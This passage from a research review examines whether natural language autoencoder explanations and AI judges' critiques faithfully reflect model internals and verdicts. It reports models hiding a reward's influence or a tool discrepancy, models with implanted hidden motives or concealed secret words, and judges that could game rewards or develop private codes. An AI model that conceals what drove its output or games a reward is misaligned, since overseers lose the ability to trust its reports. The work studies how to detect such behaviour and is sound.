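*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of explanations separately. One AI judge tried to answer questions from the explanation alone, another checked the explanation's claims against the source text, and a third counted writing defects such as contradictions and repetition.

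The researchers trained new NLAs for three open models and combined the rate of false or unsupported claims with the number of writing defects in a single index. This index rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The explanations therefore didn't get closer to the truth as FVE improved. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

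Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in their explanations, depending on the model. Yet a judge that read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One source text in the study read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation from a Qwen NLA gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about somebody's real name, which could well be enough to recognise the continuation.

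A harder test used pairs of similar texts that gave opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. The judge answered using an explanation of either the right text or its partner. Lek and colleagues measured how much more probable the correct answer was with the right text's explanation than with its partner's. This difference rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps, so the explanations came to contain more than the topic.

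But most of that increase came from the partner's explanation making the judge more confident in the wrong answer. An accurate explanation of the other text should do this, but the total therefore overstates how much the right explanation helps. Compared with no explanation, the right one added 0.31 to 0.49 nats later in training, up from 0.19 to 0.29. The maximum possible was 0.69, because without an explanation the judge was guessing between two options.

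Denamganaï found a similar gap using real chat conversations and two of the released NLAs. Each test presented a short, true description of a conversation along with up to eight alternatives. Readers of the Qwen explanations did well when the alternatives described other conversations, but much worse when the alternatives were copies of the true description with one or two claims changed. Denamganaï reported scores on a scale from 0%, the result with an explanation of an unrelated conversation, to 100%, a perfect score. On this scale, an AI reader scored 12% with the Qwen explanations, about 25% with the Gemma explanations, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself.

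These results matter for matching tests of critiques because NLA explanations would have looked excellent if tested only in Denamganaï's easy condition. The exam study by Schaus and Ronval drew its distractors at random from other students' feedback, which is closer to that easy condition than to the hard one.

### Information that squared error can't reward

Part of the problem may be the squared-error reward. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that has only two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow has length 1 and is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it contains information.

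The reconstructor must nevertheless choose a single arrow of length 1. If it guesses right, its squared error is 0 when the true arrow points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess would have an error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which also averages 2. The explanation therefore earns nothing. In general, the lowest average error that a reconstructor can achieve is

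$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation $z$. Both the horizontal pair and the full set of four average out to zero. Any information that leaves this average unchanged is invisible to the reward, even if the reconstructor is perfect.

Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has it remove the noise. Suppose the noisy arrow points up and to the right. Without the explanation, the reconstructor would have to compromise between "up" and "right", but "horizontal" tells it that the answer is "right". Adding up the improvement over many noise levels gives a reward based on how probable the explanation makes the true activation. The reward for "horizontal" is about one bit, because it halves the options.

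The table compares standard NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models.

| Model and reward | True continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
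| Apertus v1.5 8B, standard | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the explanations more accurate with little loss of usefulness, but most of their claims were still unsupported or wrong. This isn't surprising, because the new reward also favors whatever helps identify the activation, whether or not the text supports it.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

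Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of error measure. An explanation might include two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, while the second characterises it by describing what it does.

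The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the state. If the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" in an explanation already provide this, deleting the rest will leave the score unchanged. Replacing the rest with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might also leave the score unchanged. When the part describing the state does affect the score, the effect depends on how its wording shifts the reconstructor's estimate, not on whether the description is true.

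They give another example based on an earlier experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The original researchers established the role of the model's internal representation of Texas by replacing it with one of California, which made the model answer "Sacramento". A false account of what the Texas representation did would have failed that test.

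On this view, the claim-deletion results show that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. True claims help most because they are usually closest, and related falsehoods help more than unrelated ones for the same reason. Every claim in that experiment was about the input text, so the results aren't evidence about claims that describe a state.

I think the argument shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a characterising claim is true, but not that such claims are usually false. If an activation encodes an intention to soften bad news, an accurate description of that intention could help reconstruct the activation. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need explanations of activations whose function they already know.

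### Evidence that the explanations are useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some characterising claims by intervening on the model's activations. In the couplet example, they edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimated activations to the model's real activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

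In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt offered a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't replicate with the public version of the model.

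Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the state to the model's choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that all three might respond to steering in the same way. The evidence for this connection came from changing the model's state and watching its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

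Other methods have confirmed some explanations. When a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate technique that traces how internal features affect an output supported this. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers looked for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, and found them.

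NLAs have also helped with auditing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test in which an AI auditor investigated a model with an implanted hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. An auditor can follow up promising leads and discard false ones, so a tool can be valuable in auditing even if most of its individual claims are wrong.

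Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that explanations could reveal things a model failed to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared models trained to conceal a secret word with their original versions. NLA descriptions of the activation differences revealed the word for most of the models.

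All of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at revealing a book's period and the technique the model had used to solve a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

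The results are weakest for questions about what caused a decision, which matter most for critiques. Denamganaï gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out whether the hint changed the answer. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its influence from them. NLAs were also among the tools that failed to help readers in Karvonen and colleagues' study of chat responses.

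### Private codes

When a verbalizer and a reconstructor train together, they can develop a private code in which words have meanings that an outside reader would not guess. For example, the verbalizer could swap the words "cat" and "dog" while the reconstructor learns to swap them back. Every explanation that mentions either animal would then be misleading, but the reconstructions would not change.

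Denamganaï turns this into a proof. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any reversible way of relabelling texts. Then

$$(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{AV})=\text{AR}\circ\text{AV}.$$

The relabelling cancels out, so no score based only on the round trip can detect it. But a person who reads the explanations at face value would draw different conclusions, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that people will understand an explanation correctly.

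Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against one in which a false statement stands for a true one, because a faithful paraphrase or translation would preserve the false statement.

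Dingeto found such codes in a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. Dingeto then replaced it with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's explanations. The share of claims in the coded positions that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor.

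Evidence of private codes in real NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï had the Gemma reconstructor read the Qwen explanations, and it distinguished true descriptions from altered ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. When the Qwen reconstructor read the Gemma explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better by 12 percentage points, which suggests that the Gemma pair shared some conventions. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions, for unclear reasons. Readers struggled with altered descriptions from both NLAs, so private codes can't be the main reason for the difficulty.

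A verbalizer can also pass information to the reconstructor by quoting the source. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA. A short quotation is therefore enough to get much of the score, as it was for critique C.

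### What carries over to critiques

A judged output is readable text, so a tester can check a critique's claims against it directly instead of inferring their accuracy from a reconstruction. A tester can check claims about the text that produced an activation in the same way, but not claims about what the activation does.

The distinction between identifying and characterising does apply to critiques. "The answer counts 25" identifies a feature of the output, while "That is why it failed" characterises that feature's role in the verdict. Many critiques imply the second claim without stating it. When the judge that fails all short answers writes critique A, it identifies the output correctly but mischaracterises the decision.

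The blind spot in squared error can also affect critiques if the tester scores a single best guess. Suppose a wrong trip answer is equally likely to be 10 or 20 minutes too short or too long, and the critique reveals only whether the error was 10 minutes or 20. The critique halves the number of possible answers, but the reader's best guess under squared error is still the correct duration, 2 h 35 min. The average squared error also stays at 250. Scoring the probability the reader gives to the actual wrong answer avoids this, because that probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

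Private codes are a smaller concern for ordinary critiques, because the judge and the reader usually haven't been trained together. The concern would grow if someone rewarded a judge for writing critiques that let a particular reader recover the output. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI judges, so any prediction about the result is an inference from NLAs.

The most likely result is probably copying, as Allamanis and colleagues warned for descriptions of source code. An NLA's explanation is shorter than many of the texts behind the activations, which limits how much it can quote, but a critique can contain an entire short answer. If the tester banned quotations, the judge might learn to include details that help the reader guess, true or not. In a matching test, for example, "the answer counts 24 minutes" would still lead a reader to the candidate that counts 25. The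 judge and reader could also develop a code, such as calling the tone "slightly formal" whenever the answer gives a total of 2 h 25 min. Testing the critiques on a reader that wasn't part of the training would help expose the code, and comparing the critique with the output would expose the false figure.

Adding a reward for accuracy might help, but Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that timing matters. When they rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims, largely because they became vague. Applying the same rewards and penalties for fifty steps at the end of training improved accuracy with much less loss of detail. A judge trained for accuracy from the start might similarly come to write fewer critiques like A and more like B, which are hard to fault because they contain so little.

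## Other ways to check or enforce the link between critique and verdict

A recovery test compares a critique with the output and uses the verdict only as a control. Other methods use the verdict directly. A judge can work out its verdict from written evidence, or learn from feedback on both its reasons and its verdicts. Testers can check whether a critique supports the verdict, or whether following the critique improves the output.

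### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues designed a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference for judges that compare two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It can't change these notes later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

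Let $n$ be the notes, and let $z$ again stand for the rest of the prompt, such as an author label. If the scoring step really uses only the notes, then

$$p(v\mid n,x,y,z)=p(v\mid n).$$

Because the judge reaches its verdict from the notes alone, the notes must be enough to support it. With an ordinary critique, a tester has to rebuild the output and rerun the judge to find out whether the stated reasons are enough for the verdict.

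However, $z$ can still influence the notes. Suppose a label says that a textbook publisher wrote the trip answer, and the judge notes its clear layout and passes it. When the label names a weak model instead, the same judge checks the arithmetic, notes that 25 minutes should be 35, and fails the answer. Both sets of notes are accurate and fully account for the score, but neither mentions the label that determined their content. The tester can hide labels from the judge while it writes the notes, but can't hide a feature of the output itself, such as its length. A judge could also reach a verdict early and write "a clear fail" in its notes, in which case the scoring step would only repeat that verdict.

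The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print includes an instruction to score from the notes alone, but it also contains the document, both summaries and their labels. Only the instruction kept the judge from using them. Sending just the notes to a separate model would be safer.

Even so, this procedure made the judges much less likely to change their verdicts when the correct labels replaced swapped ones. Judges that considered the same four criteria without locking their notes still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, hardly better than ordinary judges.

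Most of the pairs were paraphrases, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Without labels, ordinary judges almost never gave ties, while the evidence-first judges gave them 82% to 94% of the time. A judge that keeps giving ties will look stable, but this can't explain the whole improvement, because the judges with criteria but no locked notes also gave ties 71% to 84% of the time.

Padding one of the summaries moved the evidence-first verdicts by at most 2 percentage points, but it moved the verdicts of judges with criteria alone by 9 to 14 points. This was a larger shift than for ordinary judges, perhaps because a judge can use "completeness" to justify rewarding length. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

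Notes full of quotations would also do very well in a recovery test, whether or not a label had influenced the choice of quotations.

### Training judges on their reasons

Most training for AI judges rewards only the verdict. When a judge chooses between two answers, a guess is right half the time, so this training also rewards lucky guesses and whatever critiques come with them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer. They compared judges' critiques with human critiques from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons. By this measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a small specialised judge.

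*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3 but got only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates depend heavily on the reference reasons and the matching method. Its main evidence that reasons matter comes from two judges with almost identical accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reasons did not match the reference for 40% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM's. When each judge supplied the rewards for training a smaller model, the model trained with Qwen kept improving, while the one trained with RRM got worse even though its rewards kept rising.

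Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a stricter reward. A judge earned a point only if its verdict was correct and another model classified its critique as containing the main reasons in the reference. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last column shows the average benchmark score of a smaller model after training with each judge. The smaller model scored 53.9 before this training.

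| Training of the judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Score of the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made this judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. The same training hardly affected a smaller judge's reasons on HelpSteer3.

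The reference reasons are a weak point. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged several people's reviews into one reference. For most of the other data, it was given the correct verdict and wrote reasons to fit, which is how a plausible but unfaithful critique can arise. Gemini 3 Pro also marked the judges' reasons against these references, so it isn't surprising that its own reasons had the lowest mismatch rate of any judge.

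Wang and colleagues, who had compared the reasons of o3 and o3-mini with those of experts, rewarded judges for putting the experts' reasons near the top of a list. If $H$ is the number of expert reasons, $m_k$ is 1 when the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, the reward for a correct verdict is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,m_k.$$

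If experts gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the judge gets a reward of $(1+2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons are the ones that match, it gets 0.16. A wrong verdict gets zero. Training with this reward raised the share of expert reasons that the judge gave from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it. The judge trained with this reward was also more accurate than the one trained on verdicts alone, by 3 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another.

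A reference can omit a perfectly good reason, and human references are expensive. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid references with a method called DeCert, which scores the critique on three properties:

- **Soundness:** A model breaks the critique into claims and checks each against the evidence. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage:** A model that hasn't seen the critique lists up to six important points about the two answers. The score depends on how many of them the critique addresses correctly.
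- **Decision support:** The critique's verified claims should settle the verdict even if everything it leaves out favours the other answer.

Decision support is the most direct check on the verdict. For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a critique shows only that answer A is more correct. In the worst case for A, B is better on everything else and A's balance is $0.40-0.60=-0.20$, so the critique doesn't determine the verdict. If the critique also shows that A is more complete, the worst case is $0.60-0.40=0.20$, and A wins regardless of the other two criteria.

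Sun and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to prefer critiques that scored well. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The researchers also changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. After training, the Llama judge's critique reflected the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. In 11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%, it repeated a claim that was no longer true.

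None of these rewards depends on how the judge reached its verdict. If better answers are usually longer, a judge could choose the longer answer every time, write an expert-sounding critique of the other one, and earn most of the reward. The edited pairs don't rule this out, since that judge could describe the changed fact correctly and still decide by length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the critiques reflect how the judge actually decides.

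Some evidence suggests that training a judge on critiques also affects its verdicts. Some of one judge's training data consisted of pairs of judgements with the same correct verdict, so only the critiques differed in quality. Adding these pairs raised the share of verdicts that were correct in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark. The critiques and verdicts must therefore share something inside the judge, although that doesn't make any particular critique faithful.

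### Checking the critique against the verdict

An audit checks whether the critique in an existing judgement supports the verdict. Zhang and colleagues gave a second model the output, one rubric criterion, the verdict and the critique. A critique of a failed criterion counted as supporting the verdict if it identified at least one missing or inadequate requirement, but not if it was too vague.

In seven of eight settings, critiques were more consistent with the verdict when the judge wrote the verdict first. A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the critique's reasons produced the verdict.

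A contradiction is more informative, because the stated reasons can hardly be the full basis for a verdict they oppose. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, looked for contradictions in code review by asking five models whether programs met their requirements. They used over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Among roughly 2,800 explained verdicts per model, they found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o and 147 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o's were mostly rejections whose explanations made the code sound correct, while Gemini's were mostly acceptances whose explanations described faults.

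The audit also checked explanations of correctly rejected programs against records of the real fault. The explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time but matched the recorded type of fault only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and set of tasks. Some of these mismatches seem unfair. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified this error and gave the right stopping value, so a reader could have found the faulty line from it. The audit still counted a mismatch because the fault was labeled as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

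Asking for explanations also changed some verdicts. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 74.1% when it had to explain the verdict afterwards. Because GPT-4o gave its verdict before writing the explanation, the request for an explanation must have caused the change. On the same tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, and Mistral's small model rejected fewer correct programs when asked to explain.

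Audits by models can also be unreliable. In their study of human feedback, Wang and colleagues had people label 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. When models judged the critiques directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 49%. When the models compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but auditors who rely on a model, as Jin and Chen did with GPT-4o, should probably test it before trusting it.

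### Trying the critique out

If a critique identifies a real fault, following it should improve the output. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging critiques by whether they lead to such improvements, because a correct verdict is a poor guide to a critique's quality. In an existing benchmark, human evaluators rated about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts as low quality.

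*RealCritic* gives a model a question and a solution, and asks for a critique and a corrected solution. The critique counts as successful if the corrected solution reaches the right answer. Half of the original solutions were already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 55.1% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%.

GPT-4o scored higher, at 58.6%, when it solved the same questions from scratch. A model can therefore succeed by ignoring both the solution and its own critique. Tang and colleagues recognised this and tried to prevent it with the wording of the prompt and a later check. A cleaner method, used in recovery tests, is to give the critique to a different model and subtract the score that model gets without the critique.

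Zhang and colleagues tested feedback on open-ended medical and scientific questions. One round of revision improved the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. These gains were measured against the unrevised answer, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt alone. The judge wrote this feedback separately from the critiques that accompanied its verdicts, after choosing from a fixed list of possible improvements, so the result doesn't apply to those critiques.

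In the same study, judges that scored each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better-trained models than pass-or-fail judges in 10 of 16 comparisons. However, their critiques supported their verdicts less often in 7 of 8 settings.

When a critique proposes a repair to code, testers can run it. When a model rejected a program and suggested a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions. They overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved identically, or if only the original passed. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on the largest set of tasks, with only a slight rise in wrongful acceptances. Much of this drop was to be expected, because the checks included the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass.

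Testing the suggested fix shows whether the alleged fault is real, but the model may have based its verdict on a fault that wasn't there. A fault can also be real without being the reason for the verdict. For example, critique A would help anyone correct the trip answer, even if it came from a judge that fails all short answers.

### Judges that follow a known rule

To find out whether recovery scores track faithfulness, a researcher needs judges whose real reasons are known for certain. Computer programs are the simplest choice. One program could apply the duration judge's rule and another the length judge's. Both would give the trip answer a failing verdict, so the researcher could attach critique A to either verdict. The critique would be faithful for the first program and unfaithful for the second.

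| Test of critique A | Duration judge | Length judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reader recovers the wrong figures | Yes | Yes |
| Critique supports the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Critique leads to the right answer | Yes | Yes |
| Judge passes the answer after the repair | Yes | No |
| Reader predicts verdicts on the corrected and longer versions | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The first three tests can't distinguish the judges, because they use only the task, output, verdict and critique, which are the same in both columns. If every critique appeared equally often with each judge, the faithful and unfaithful critiques would have identical sets of recovery scores, so the area under the curve would be 0.5, or chance. The rewards for good reasons would fail the same way. The last two tests can detect the difference because they run the judge on other outputs.

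Assigning the critiques therefore guarantees a failure. Real judges may still write critiques that make the output easier to recover when they are being faithful, perhaps because a judge that omits its real reason tends to write vague remarks. To test this, the researcher could train language models to judge by secret rules and then let them write their own critiques. Some rules should concern the output, such as its length or a particular phrase, and others should concern something outside it, such as an author label. Before collecting critiques, the researcher should confirm that each judge follows its rule on new outputs, especially where a sensible judge would reach a different verdict.

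The next step is to sort the critiques by whether they state the rule and compare the two groups' recovery scores. The groups should have similar amounts of detail and quotation, or a difference in scores might reflect only those. Results for each rule should stay separate, because a critique that openly attributes its verdict to an author label doesn't help a reader recover the output, so it could score worse than an unfaithful critique that describes the text.

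Arunkumar V used rule systems and Dingeto used artificial activations, so both knew the right answer in advance. This let them find problems in related measures. Neither study tested critiques from AI judges.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. With 200 faithful and 200 unfaithful critiques, the standard error of the area under the curve would be about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a modest link (an area of 0.6) from no link.
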